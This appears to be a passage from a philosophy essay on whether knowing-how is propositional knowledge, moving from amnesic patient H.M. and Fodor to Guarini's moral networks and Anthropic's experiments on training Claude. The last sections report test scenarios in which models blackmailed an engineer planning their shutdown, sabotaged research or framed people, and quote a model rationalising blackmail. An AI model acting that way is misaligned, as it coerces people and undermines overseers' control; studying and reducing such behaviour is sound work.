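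De Brigard thinks the last session, three weeks later, is evidence against that reading. This time the experimenter gave D.A. a trial in which the object was already in the right position. He then did as well as the healthy participants without any verbal instruction, although he did no better on most tests of what he remembered about the tools. De Brigard concludes that whatever allowed him to begin was fleeting and probably not a declarative memory. An intellectualist could reply that D.A. learned what to do by seeing where the object was, just as he might have learned it from a sentence, and the scores don't rule this out.

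### What H.M. learned and failed to learn

De Brigard mainly criticizes Devitt's side of the argument. Devitt wrote that psychologists "speak with one voice" on this matter, but the original studies of H.M. are less clear-cut than the textbook version. One task required participants to find a path through a square array of 100 metal bolts by touching them one at a time and listening for a click that signalled an error. Healthy people learned the path in about 17 trials, making about 92 errors. H.M. still had not learned it when the researchers stopped after 215 trials, in which he made 2,877 errors. He eventually learned a path on a much smaller array after 155 trials, but this did not help him learn a slightly longer path that included it. When he practised keeping a stylus on a moving target, he stopped improving at about half the level that healthy people reached.

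H.M. also learned some facts. When researchers showed him pairs of names and asked which belonged to a famous person, he chose correctly for 88 per cent of the people who had become famous after his operation, and he could give precise information about 12 of them. He also remembered parts of his instructions. Suzanne Corkin, who tested him in the 1960s, reported that from the third session onwards he accurately described a task in which he had to follow two moving tracks, one with each hand. This is awkward both for Devitt, whose argument requires H.M. to have lacked knowledge of facts, and for Stanley and Krakauer, whose argument requires him to have depended on being given the instructions again.

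Three other patients, known as Beth, Jon and Kate, suffered damage to the hippocampus at birth or in childhood and had profound amnesia for events, but they still learned enough facts to finish school. De Brigard also cites imaging studies in which the hippocampus was active while healthy people learned sequences of movements. He concludes that the two memory systems are not fully independent, and that the usual argument against intellectualism therefore has a false premise.

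Devitt might not need full independence. Intellectualism is a claim about all knowing-how, so a single clear case of knowing-how without the corresponding knowing-that would refute it. H.M.'s mirror tracing looks like the best candidate, since De Brigard counts it among the few motor tasks on which H.M. matched healthy people. But one would have to show that H.M. did not know the relevant proposition. The experimenters had told him what to do, and a test of recall or recognition could easily miss the proposition that intellectualists have in mind, that *this* is a way for him to trace the star. H.M.'s poor memory for events shows that he had forgotten the previous session, but not that he had forgotten everything he learned in it.

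De Brigard agrees that none of this vindicates intellectualism. He argues that "knowing-how" and "knowing-that" do not correspond to any categories in the science of memory. Knowing-how is not procedural memory, and it does not depend on procedural memory alone. The same is true of knowing-that and declarative memory. Before an experiment could favour either side, someone would have to say what observable difference knowing the proposition makes. Stanley and Krakauer also reject the usual identification of each kind of knowledge with a kind of memory, but De Brigard thinks they still need to explain what their "knowledge component" amounts to in an experiment.

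### Evidence from sentences

Stanley and Williamson originally argued for intellectualism on the grounds that "knows how to" shares its grammar with phrases such as "knows where to". It would be surprising if "knows" reported knowledge of a proposition before "where", "when" and "why", but something else before "how".

Other linguistic evidence also supports treating knowing-how as propositional. Schwartz and Drayson mention a case that David Carr described in 1979. A dancer performs a piece called *Improvisation No. 15*, whose movements happen to spell out Gray's "Elegy" in semaphore. He may know how to perform the *Improvisation* without knowing how to recite the "Elegy" in semaphore, even though the movements are identical. Ascriptions of belief follow the same pattern. A person can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although both are Venus.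 Carr's case is harder to explain if knowing-how is simply the ability to make certain movements.

Critics doubt that grammar can tell us much about the mind. Martin Roth and Robert Cummins said that no sane epistemology would let the semantics of ordinary talk "substitute for serious neuroscience or psychology". Devitt was less hostile to semantics, but he thought that no semantic theory was well enough established to overturn the evidence about skill. He seems right to me about how much confidence each deserves. We say that the sun rises, but the grammar of that sentence is not evidence about astronomy. However, we can study the sun independently of grammar, whereas we can study knowing-how that way only if we have already decided which psychological states the phrase refers to.

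In *Evidence for anti-intellectualism about know-how from a sentence recognition task*, Harmon and Horne (2016) ran two experiments to test whether ordinary speakers think about knowing-how in the way that the grammar suggests. They used memory for sentences as an implicit measure of which concepts participants had in mind, rather than asking for opinions of the philosophical theories. Tasks of this kind rely on people's tendency to misremember what a passage implied as something it stated. For example, someone who reads that a woman swam across a lake may later think they read that she could swim. Such errors give researchers a clue to which ideas people connect. Harmon and Horne report that people's concept of knowing-how is closer to anti-intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something consists in having the appropriate skills or abilities.

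This is hard to reconcile with the survey about Pat, the ski instructor whom most respondents credited with knowing how to do stunts he could not perform. But the survey measured people's considered verdicts on one unusual case, while the other study measured associations they form while reading, and the two may not match. If Barker is right that "Pat knows how to do the stunts" is ambiguous, the survey might also reveal little about the sense of "knows how" that philosophers dispute. Even a clear result about the ordinary concept would not settle what knowing-how is. People could connect knowing-how with ability because the two usually occur together, or their concept could be mistaken.

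### Do the two methods test the same claim?

Glick proposed in a 2011 paper that the linguists' evidence and the psychologists' evidence may not conflict, because philosophers use "intellectualism" for two different claims. The weaker claim is that knowing-how is a relation to a proposition. The stronger claim adds that a person who knows how can put the proposition into words and use it in reasoning, and that knowing-how is subject to Gettier cases, in which a justified belief is true only by luck and so falls short of knowledge. Glick thinks that the grammar of "knows how" supports at most the weaker claim, and that H.M. and similar patients are evidence against the stronger one.

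If a person finds their way around town with a mental map that puts the station north of the river, it seems natural to say that they know that the station is north of the river. A philosopher can call this knowledge propositional because it relates the person to a proposition, even if nothing in their brain has the structure of a sentence. A cognitive scientist who calls only sentence-like representations "propositional" would say that the map isn't propositional. They could both be right, because they mean different things by the word.

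Schwartz and Drayson reject this reconciliation. They argue that both sides are trying to answer the same question about what knowing-how is, and they have good textual evidence for this. Stanley says that his view concerns the nature of knowledge and not only the meaning of sentences, and that discussions of semantics are often really discussions of metaphysics. Devitt says that the nature of knowing-how comes first and that science should inform our account of it. If both sides are answering the same question, they cannot both be right, because one says that knowing-how is a relation to a proposition and the other denies it.

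I think Schwartz and Drayson are right about what the parties intend, but that doesn't refute Glick's suggestion. Two people can intend to answer the same question even if one of them has evidence that bears only on a related one. To get from "skills don't involve sentence-like representations" to "skills don't involve knowledge of propositions", Devitt must also assume that knowing a proposition requires such representations. Stanley denies this, saying his view is neutral about how the brain realises knowledge. Schwartz and Drayson reply that he can't treat the matter as irrelevant if he also accepts that cognitive science informs our account of mental states. It is fair to ask Stanley for an argument here, but their reply doesn't give Devitt one for his assumption.

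### When scientific findings count

Schwartz and Drayson's most serious charge is that intellectualists count scientific findings as evidence when they help and reinterpret them when they don't. Stanley accepts that scientists might discover that our one concept of knowledge covers several kinds of thing. He also says that knowing-how could be a kind of knowing-that even if scientists could make no sense of beliefs and other ordinary attitudes to propositions. Stanley and Krakauer use H.M.'s need for instructions as evidence that skill involves knowledge. But in the same paper they say that an uncontroversial claim about what skilled people know is enough to refute a basic presupposition of neuroscience, that skill is identical to procedural knowledge.

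The charge extends to Pavese, who has used the science of motor control to explain practical modes of presentation. In that science, a motor representation is an internal state that helps turn an intention, such as to pour a drink, into particular movements. Pavese takes these representations to express methods for carrying out tasks. Schwartz and Drayson object that a person can't grasp them in the way her theory requires. When experimenters move a target while someone is pointing at it, the person can adjust their hand without noticing either the target's movement or their own adjustment. It is hard to see how such a representation could be part of a thought that the person grasps.

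Schwartz and Drayson say they have no stake in whether intellectualism is true, and they don't insist that philosophers defer to science. Intellectualists could consistently say that the nature of knowing-how is not an empirical question, which would make the evidence from H.M. irrelevant, whatever it shows. They could instead accept both kinds of evidence and explain how to weigh them. But they can't wait to see each result before deciding whether that kind of result matters.

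The charge is a little unfair, because Stanley and Krakauer do give a reason for resisting the standard interpretation of H.M. They argue that it confuses categories in neuroscience with ordinary mental kinds. De Brigard reached a similar conclusion from the memory research itself. Stanley and Krakauer's critics were also selective, since they cited H.M.'s success at mirror tracing but not his failure in the maze.

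One critic, Charles Wallis, did say what would change his mind. He wrote in 2008 that reducing knowing-how to propositional knowledge requires that the knowledge be propositional, or at least encoded in language-like expressions, and that those expressions help cause the performance. Stanley need not accept this standard.

Anyone who wants to use a training experiment in this dispute should do the same before it is run. Bayes' theorem shows why they can't count only the favourable outcome. In the earlier example, the person who put the likelihoods at 0.9 and 0.2 became much more confident in intellectualism when the constitution-trained model did better. If that model fails to do better, the same person's probability should fall from 0.5 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 0.11. Someone who already knows that they would blame a failure on the wrong texts, or on a merely theoretical grasp of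 the right ones, doesn't really hold those likelihoods. Theirs are closer to the 0.6 and 0.5 that the other person chose. With those likelihoods, a failure would lower the probability only to about 0.44, and a success would hardly raise it.

An anti-intellectualist has to make a similar commitment. If they want to present a model as another H.M. because it acts on a principle it cannot state, they should say beforehand how anyone could tell that the model lacks the relevant propositional knowledge, and what they would conclude if it turned out to have that knowledge.

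## Earlier arguments from machines to knowing-how

Philosophers were using computers to argue about knowing-how more than fifty years before anyone could train a language model on a constitution. Jerry Fodor made the first well-known argument of this kind, in favour of intellectualism. By the 1990s, other philosophers were using a different sort of machine to argue for the opposite view.

### Fodor's little man

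Fodor's "The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation" (1968) opens with a deliberately silly account of how people tie their shoes. A little man in the person's head keeps a library, and when the person wants to tie their shoes, he fetches a volume called *Tying One's Shoes*. He reads the instruction to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand and presses a button marked with the same words, and the hand moves. When he reads the word "end", he puts the book back. The online collection The Mind is Metaphor reproduces the passage under the title *There is a little man who lives in one's head*.

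Ryle's regress seems to threaten this story, because the little man has to read intelligently and so appears to need a little man of his own. Fodor gives him subordinates instead. In another extract in Pasanek's The Mind is a Metaphor (2011), the little man calls a shop foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, who oversees workers with still smaller jobs, such as flexing a finger. The regress stops if this division of labour ends in jobs that a mechanism can do without consulting anything. In a passage from the same collection, Fodor says that the little man only stands in for psychological faculties that nobody could yet specify.

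Fodor saw computers as a reason to think that the division can end. As Schwartz and Drayson summarise his reasoning, a computer's knowing how to multiply can consist in running a sequence of rule-governed operations. A person's knowing how might consist in the same thing, even if the person can't say what the operations are. This is a good reply to the claim that Ryle's regress makes the idea incoherent.

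Fodor also wanted to show that people do have such knowledge. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- A person knows how to do something but cannot explain how.
- Some sequence of instructions would answer the question of how one does it.
- The best simulation of the person's behaviour works by running through that sequence.
- So the person tacitly knows the answer, and the instructions state what they know.

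Stich and Nichols call the paper perhaps the earliest philosophical account of explaining behaviour by knowledge that the agent has no conscious access to.

### From the simulation to the person

The last step is the weak one. Fodor defended it with the principle that like effects have like causes, but similar behaviour can have very different causes. One program might multiply seven by six by adding up six sevens, and another by looking up the answer in a stored table, and both would print 42. If "the best simulation" means only the one that gives the same answers as the person, the two programs are equally good, but we would attribute different tacit knowledge to the person depending on which one we chose.

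One could compare timing as well as answers. The adding program takes longer as the second number grows, while the table does not, so a person who slows down as the program does is probably not using a table. This is a sensible way to do psychology, but the evidence comes from timing the person, and the machine helps only in working out what to look for.

An extreme case of the same problem is Blockhead, a machine Ned Block imagined in 1981. Researchers have stored in it a good answer to every question a judge might ask, and it retrieves them. Blockhead behaves just like an intelligent adult, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports a consensus among philosophers that it would not be intelligent. The paper argues that language models are more than Blockheads because they can blend patterns from their training data into new outputs, though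 they can also repeat long stretches of it word for word.

W. V. Quine had a related worry about tacit rules. King (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, explains Quine's distinction between fitting a rule and being guided by one. A person's behaviour fits any number of rules that have the same results. Quine accepted that a rule can guide someone who can state it, but he could not make sense of a person unknowingly following one particular rule out of all those that fit. Chomsky answered that evidence leaves several theories open in physics too, and that nobody thinks this is fatal to physics. That seems right, and Fodor could give the same answer, but he would then need to find out what goes on inside the person. Martin Davies later proposed a test of this kind, which checks whether a single inner cause lies behind all the performances that a rule covers.

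It is also unclear whether Fodor's conclusion is intellectualist. He speaks of "propositions, maxims, or instructions" interchangeably, but an instruction such as "take the left end in the left hand" is neither true nor false, so nobody can know it the way one knows that Paris is in France. An intellectualist can restate it as the proposition that taking the left end is the first step in a way to tie a shoe, but a computer that obeys the instruction may not represent that proposition.

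### No pamphlet on speaking Latin well

In the passage quoted at the start of Pasanek (2011), Fodor agrees that the little man has a pamphlet on speaking Latin but none on speaking it fluently. This concession matters a good deal for conduct. If speaking Latin well required its own instructions, following those instructions well would require more, and Ryle's regress would start again. Someone who speaks Latin well does the same thing as someone who merely speaks it, but does it better, and people improve by practising.

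On Fodor's account, the doctor who sounded like a safety announcement and the older nurse would be using the same pamphlet, *Breaking Bad News*, and her tact would lie in how she carries out its instructions. Ryle could accept nearly all of this. The difference between the doctor and the nurse is the part of moral competence that is hard to explain, and Fodor places it outside the instructions.

An intellectualist doesn't have to agree with Fodor here. Much of what makes a conversation tactful looks like a separate task, such as checking whether the other person wants company, and that task can have its own written instructions. A long constitution consists largely of such instructions. The regress shows only that the instructions can't go on forever, so a reader must eventually carry one out well without being told how.

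### Moral knowledge without stated rules

Fodor's computer followed instructions that programmers had written, but nobody writes such instructions for artificial neural networks, including language models. These networks learn from examples by adjusting the weights on their connections, and they can then often sort examples they weren't trained on.

In the 1990s, Paul Churchland took such networks as a model of moral knowledge. On his view, a child who meets many cases of cruelty, sharing and broken promises learns to group new cases with old ones, much as a network learns to recognise faces. The child acquires a skill of recognising and responding to situations. The rules that adults state summarise only part of that skill, and they don't produce it.

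Andy Clark, who was also sympathetic to neural networks, replied that people still use stated rules in moral thought, both to point out a feature that someone else has missed and to work through a disagreement together. If the nurse tells the doctor afterwards that he should watch where people look, her sentence may change what he notices next time, even though it does not contain her skill. Clark's point is compatible with the view that each person's moral knowledge is mostly skill, but it makes it hard to dismiss the rules as useless.

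Churchland's argument has the same gap as Fodor's. Fodor's machine followed instructions and Churchland's learned from examples because their builders had designed them to, so both men still had to argue that people are like the machine. Networks look a little more like brains than programs do, which helps Churchland somewhat, but that resemblance doesn't show that a network and a child sort moral cases in the same way.

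It is also unclear whether neural networks work without principles. *Mind, morals, and reasons* (1996) used research on these networks to argue that moral knowledge may be general even if thinking of it as exceptionless rules isn't helpful. The clearest attempt to look inside a trained network for principles came later.

### Guarini's Jack and Jill cases

The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks moral questions have right answers but nobody needs principles to find them. His critics asked how anyone could then learn the difference between right and wrong. In 1999 he suggested that neural networks might show how. Marcello Guarini took up the suggestion by training small networks on moral cases, and published an analysis of one in 2013.

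In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, and the description adds motives and consequences from a list of six motives and eight consequences. The network processes the case one phrase at a time, keeping a copy of its earlier internal state as a working memory, and its final output should be 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267. He had tried giving it a verdict only at the end of each case, but it learned much better when it also had to classify the case along the way.

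Some of the cases come from Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion, which asks readers to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist who will die if they unplug themselves. Guarini trained the network to accept letting someone die to gain freedom from an imposed burden, and to reject killing someone for the same reason. After training on four cases of each kind, the network gave the expected verdict on all 33 test cases of each kind.

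The network also classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible when no reason followed, although Guarini had never directly trained it on cases without a reason. When he replaced the action with a meaningless signal and left only the freedom from a burden, the network's output was "permissible". So killing seemed to count against an action and freedom from a burden in favour of it, even when each appeared without the other.

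Guarini then looked at the network's internal representations. The network has 24 hidden units between its input and its output, so each case corresponds to a point in a space of 24 dimensions. To compare a case with a group of cases, he used the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how spread out the group is:

> D = √[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)]

Here x is the case, m is the average of the group, and S is a matrix that records how the group varies in each direction. In one dimension, D is the case's distance from the average, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose one group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, and another has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. A case at 4 is closer to the second group's average, but its Mahalanobis distance is 1 from the first group and 2 from the second.

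By this measure, a case of killing to escape an imposed burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network ultimately classified it as impermissible. According to Guarini, this happens because both features keep their direction throughout the network while their weights change. Freedom from a burden outweighs killing in the hidden units, but killing outweighs freedom at the output. He calls this kind of tendency a contributory standard, which in the version he uses determines whether a feature counts for or against an action, but not by how much.

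Guarini argues that this is hard to reconcile with the more extreme views on Dancy's side. If killing-to-escape-a-burden counted only as an indivisible whole, there would be no reason for it to resemble cases of letting die more than cases of killing for revenge. More generally, if features had no tendencies outside the cases in which they occur, a learner would have to store every verdict separately and could not judge new cases. Dancy sees this danger and allows that features have default tendencies, which other features can reverse. In an earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini had already doubted whether Dancy's view could explain why some cases seem more alike than others.

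This result may be partly due to the training, which required a running verdict as the phrases arrived and so somewhat favored giving each phrase its own weight. Guarini doesn't claim that larger systems would work in the same way. He also raises the possibility that a system's representations could show strong general tendencies even if nobody could list the conditions on them in a usable number of words. Such a system would have learned something general that no constitution could state in full, which is close to what McDowell expects of a virtuous person.

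Guarini's network is some evidence that a learner can acquire general standards from examples without anyone stating them. It is less clear whether the network *knows* the standards. An intellectualist can call them tacit knowledge, and Guarini himself describes them as implicit in the connections. A follower of Ryle can say that the standards describe what the network does, as the rules of grammar describe what a child says. In Quine's terms, the experiment shows more clearly that the network fits the standards than that they guide it.

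### Who picks out the relevant facts?

Guarini's network does not have to select the relevant features of a case, because someone has already decided that the motive matters and the colour of Jack's coat does not. Guarini accepts that this is a serious limit. A person who learns the concept of autonomy may suddenly see what rape and slavery have in common, while his network would have to be retrained on cases that mention autonomy. That sudden change also seems to be an example of what Clark thought words could do.

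In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, many of them from crowd workers. Users could ask about a new situation in ordinary language, and Delphi replied with a short verdict such as "it's rude". In CleanTechnica's *Put This AI Ethics Bot To The Test* (2021), Delphi would not approve of going back in time to kill the infant Hitler, but it became more willing when the reporter put the question more simply. The reporter concluded that Delphi seemed to grasp that saving lives is good but not who Hitler was, and that its main difficulty would be understanding situations.

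One reporter's questions are not a systematic test. Delphi's developers, writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, were more favourable about new situations. They found that Delphi generalised well to these, but they also found inconsistencies and widespread social biases. Delphi is also a poor example of learning from cases alone, because it began as a pretrained language model and its training text had included stated principles too. Moreover, it only gives verdicts, and someone who can reliably say that a remark was rude may still make rude remarks.

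### The parallel dispute about empiricism

Philosophers have had a similar argument about whether neural networks support empiricism, which says roughly that the mind gets its ideas from experience. In 2018, Cameron Buckner argued that image-recognition networks vindicate David Hume's account of how people form abstract ideas. Childers and colleagues replied in 2023 that these networks succeed only because engineers build biases into them, which they thought undermined the empiricist reading. An image network, for instance, has filters that detect the same feature wherever it appears in the picture.

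King rejects their reply because empiricists have always accepted some innate equipment. Quine described the behaviourist as "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate apparatus". Even Chomsky, on the other side, said the dispute was about what the innate structure is like, not whether it exists. The dispute over knowing-how has a similar ambiguity. If a model learns tact from a text, an intellectualist may credit the text and a Rylean may credit the learning machinery that used it.

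King's main objection applies to both sides. He thinks that how a machine learns matters to a debate about people only if people learn in the same way, and he gives two reasons to think they don't. People connect words with what they see and touch, and they need far less text. He cites estimates that a child encounters 10 million tokens a year and that a language model is trained on about 300 billion, which a child would need 30,000 years to encounter. Millière and Buckner put the training total at 3.6 trillion tokens for a later model, Google's PaLM 2.

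King goes too far in inferring that people and models must have different underlying competences. Two learners can reach the same competence by different routes, as the two nurses who trained differently may have done. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, treats whether networks and human minds use similar mechanisms as an open question. He agrees that the amount of text used in training limits what we can learn from most language models about how children learn, but he thinks models trained on more realistic amounts might be more informative. King's objection still succeeds against anyone who takes the similarity for granted.

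### What an existence proof can show

Some claims about learning apply to machines as well as people. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because they can recombine the parts. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a neural network would either fail to explain this ability or merely be a new way of building a system that manipulates symbols by rules.

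Millière describes a 2023 experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni that bears on the first half of the dilemma. They trained a standard network on a stream of artificial tasks, each with its own way of combining instructions. The network then recombined familiar elements about as accurately as people did, with similar errors, although nobody had built in rules for combining them. This is an existence proof, since a single such network is enough to refute the claim that no network can learn to do this without built-in rules.

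The second half of the dilemma remains, since the network may have learned to implement the rules. McGrath and Russin (2024) argue in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* that this would still be worth knowing, because the details could show that the rules differ from what theorists had assumed. If a model trained on examples behaves tactfully, an intellectualist can likewise say that it has learned to implement propositions about tact. This is a fair hypothesis, but the model's tactful behaviour doesn't confirm it.

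Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, tested Chomsky's claim that language models can't tell possible human languages from impossible ones. If he is right, they should learn both equally well. Wang and Ma trained small GPT-2 models on English, on English with every sentence reversed, and on English with negation placed according to whether the number of words was odd or even. The models did worst on reversed English, where their final loss, a measure of prediction error, was up to 2.25 times as high as for ordinary English. The odd-or-even rule made almost no difference on the larger dataset, and an older type of network learned all three languages about equally well.

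Wang and Ma ran each condition only once, so some of these differences may be chance. If the result holds up, it counts against the claim that language models in general learn any language as well as any other. Wang and Ma don't think it shows how children learn, and they say that not every conclusion about machines carries over to people.

In general, a machine can be a counterexample to the claim that nothing could learn a certain thing in a certain way, but only if it really learned that thing in that way. Even then, people may learn it differently. If a machine fails, the task may still be possible, since another machine, or the same one with better training, might succeed.

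### Ryle's claim about truths

If Ryle meant that no learner could become good at chess by learning truths alone, a machine that learned only truths about chess and then played well would refute him. Current language models don't qualify, because their pretraining included records of games as well as remarks about chess. A similar test for moral conduct would require training a model from scratch on text that left out every demonstration of such conduct, including the small ones in explanations.

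Even that model would be compatible with Ryle's view of what cleverness consists in. He could say that the model developed its skill from the truths, but that the skill does not consist in knowing them. A machine could also be the counterexample to intellectualism that H.M. was supposed to be, but someone would have to show that it does not know the relevant proposition, which proved difficult in his case.

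An ordinary chess program illustrates the disagreement between Ryle and Fodor. Programmers can give a computer the rules of chess, a way of scoring positions and a procedure for looking several moves ahead, and it will beat most people. Fodor could say that everything it needs is written down, including the procedure. But a stored procedure does nothing until the processor carries it out, and adding another line that says "carry out the lines above" would not help, just as adding premises did not help Lewis Carroll's pupil. So Ryle seems right that something besides the stored text has to put it to use, and Fodor seems right that a very simple mechanism with no knowledge of chess can do this.

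## Experiments that compare written principles with demonstrations

Nobody seems to have run the proposed test exactly as described, with one copy of a model learning only from stated principles and another only from examples. The closest experiment is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The researchers compared several kinds of training text to find out which would stop Claude models from resorting to blackmail in simulated dilemmas, as earlier ones sometimes had.

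The researchers' overall impression was that teaching the principles behind good conduct can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both works best. Nearly all the lessons they compared mixed principles with examples, so the result supports intellectualism less than it seems to. Anthropic also produced the figures itself and doesn't release its models' weights, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiments.

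### What the dilemmas measure

Each test puts a model in a fictional workplace and gives it a goal, tools such as email, and a chance to serve the goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one story, the model's goal is to serve American interests. It learns from emails that a man called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him. In the other stories, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

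The misalignment rate is the proportion of runs in which the model does the wrong thing. Claude Sonnet 4's rate averaged 22 per cent across the three kinds of story. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter post about the same work, reports that Opus 4, a model from the same generation, chose blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs.

A low rate is not quite the same as moral competence, because a model that blackmails Kyle may already know that blackmail is wrong. In one response that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model writes that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", calls this an ethical grey area, and decides that its goal matters more. A doctor who knows how to break bad news gently can still choose to be cruel, and we learn nothing from his cruelty about what his knowledge consists in. If the added training only changed what the model was inclined to do, the results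 have little to do with knowing-how. McDowell would resist separating knowledge from inclination in this way, because he thinks that a virtuous person who sees what a situation requires is thereby moved to do it. Most others in the dispute accept that someone can know how to do something and decide not to.

### Refusals with and without reasons

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, sampled its responses, and used another model to discard those in which the assistant gave in to temptation. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, some 30 million tokens. Each transcript showed an assistant resisting almost the same temptation as in the tests, yet the misalignment rate fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

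Next, they sampled responses under extra instructions, such as to think carefully about AI's role in the world and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the resulting transcripts. The assistant still refused, but it now talked more about its values. In one transcript, it could have altered performance data to its own advantage, but it said this would falsify records and planned to object openly to the unfair measure instead. The best set of such transcripts brought the rate down to about 3 per cent. The researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference.

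An intellectualist can cite this result as support, because both sets show the assistant refusing and the more successful one adds statements about why it should refuse. The model also learned from reasons written in its visible answers, since the researchers had switched off the separate hidden reasoning that some models produce before answering.

But the plain refusals also contained reasons. In the published example, an assistant that diagnoses faults in boats declines to sabotage a rival system because that "would compromise my integrity", though it spends far more of its answer on a damaged propeller and the rival's poor safety record. So the comparison is between refusals with a little moral reasoning and refusals with a lot of it.

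Another explanation has nothing to do with principles. The plain refusals were Claude's own ordinary responses with the bad ones removed, so training on them may have reinforced what the model already did some of the time, whereas the extra instructions produced responses it would not usually have given. To separate the two explanations, one would want refusals that were equally unusual and careful but left out the ethics. Kutasov and colleagues list no instruction to write such refusals.

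Ryle's view can also accommodate the small effect of the 10,000 examples. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle distinguishes drill, which produces habits by repetition, from training, which uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement. The plain refusals look like drill. A transcript in which the assistant weighs its options shows it exercising judgement, and Ryle would expect a pupil to learn more from that. On this reading, the model learned a way of deliberating, and the sentences about honesty are part of deliberating that way.

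A more sceptical possibility is that the model learned only to sound thoughtful. *Reflect* (2026) raises this worry about models fine-tuned on answers produced with the guidance of written principles. The models may have copied the structure of good answers and named the right principles while the substance stayed poor, which would make their faults harder to detect. This is a possible explanation of one result, and it applies less to the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, whose tests measure what the model does about Kyle rather than how well it talks about him.

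### Advice to people in dilemmas

A model trained on near-copies of a test may do well on the test without behaving well in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and it almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. The researchers therefore built another dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

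In one randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automatic defences act on more of the network without human approval. The approval rule was introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to name a new threshold, says the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

Training on three million tokens of such advice reduced the misalignment rate to roughly 1 per cent, about the same as training on 85 million tokens of the reasoned refusals. Kutasov and colleagues give the rate as "zero" in their introduction, but a later comparison in the same post implies about 1 per cent. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct.

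Intellectualists should probably like this result most. The model practised advising people in conversation and became better at resisting temptation when acting alone with tools. If it had learned a reason against coercing people, it could use that reason in both settings. Ryle, by contrast, thought that behaving well and advising well were separate accomplishments, and that a good adviser might behave badly.

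However, the advice is also a demonstration. When the assistant leaves the threshold to the people who run the grid, it lets humans make a decision that it might have tried to influence, which is also what it must do in the story about Kyle. A Rylean can say that the model practised restraint in one setting and carried it into another. The subject matter was also closer to the tests than one would expect from the format. To produce the dataset, the researchers told Claude that they were worried about models taking extreme action in their own interest, and asked it for relevant principles from the constitution.

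They then tried preparing the advice with some steps left out. Skipping the step that improved the users' questions raised the misalignment rate to 2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. In the last step, a fresh copy of Claude read each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the assistant's answer to fit that section better. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent, not much lower than the model's initial 22 per cent.

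The constitution made a large difference by guiding the copy of Claude that rewrote the lessons, but the model in training saw only the rewritten advice. It was like a student nurse who never reads the hospital's guidelines but learns from a mentor who checks them before every demonstration. If the student turns out well, a Rylean will credit the better demonstrations. An intellectualist will reply that the mentor also explained what she was doing, and that the student learned the guidelines from her explanations. We can't tell from the experiment who is right, because the rewriting could have improved both the recommendations and the reasons given for them. A version of the experiment that kept the improved recommendations but deleted the reasons would help settle this.

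### Constitution documents and stories

In a separate experiment, the researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning to train a base model, which has had only pretraining, on texts about principles. The documents took forms such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and many discussed Claude's constitution. Others were fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The researchers then gave the model a small amount of ordinary chat training so that it could hold a conversation. Its blackmail rate was 19 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a model that was not trained on the documents.

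Comparing this with the fall from 22 to 3 per cent doesn't show that demonstrations work better than documents. The 65 per cent is a rate of blackmail in a model with little training after the base stage, while the 22 per cent is an average over three kinds of wrongdoing in a finished model. The amounts of text also differed enormously. One collection of documents and stories, which lowered the blackmail rate from over 60 per cent to 25, ran to over 300 million tokens, whereas the advice came to 3 million. Kutasov and colleagues didn't report an experiment in which the same model learned the same content from documents alone and from demonstrations alone.

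The documents also contained demonstrations. Claude wrote them and could include sample conversations as long as they showed the assistant acting in line with the constitution. The stories went further, because a narrator could describe both what a character did and what it was thinking as it decided. When the researchers added about 12,000 stories to their other documents, measured misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. In another experiment, training on 14 million tokens of stories alone also reduced misconduct significantly, though none of these stories was written to be about blackmail. The researchers think the stories worked partly by changing the expectations about AI characters that the model had learned in pretraining.

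An anti-intellectualist can therefore treat the 19 per cent as a success for examples, but an intellectualist can point out that the narrators kept explaining the characters' reasons. McDowell describes a similar mixture, in which pupils learn from particular cases together with some talk about why a certain action is the thing to do.

The content of the constitution makes it even harder to interpret the result as evidence for rules. Anthropic describes the constitution as a holistic document that explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them, and expects this to make good values more likely. For most matters, Anthropic favours judgement over rigid rules. A model's improvement after studying such a text does not show that anyone can codify good conduct, and the model may have learned mainly from the worked explanations.

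Kutasov and colleagues also compared documents with conversations that had nearly the same content. They turned each document in several sets into a conversation in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the document's information. Models trained on the documents did better on factual questions about the constitution and on a test for invented claims about it, but only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that a model gets most of its facts from documents during pretraining and learns from conversations how to use them.

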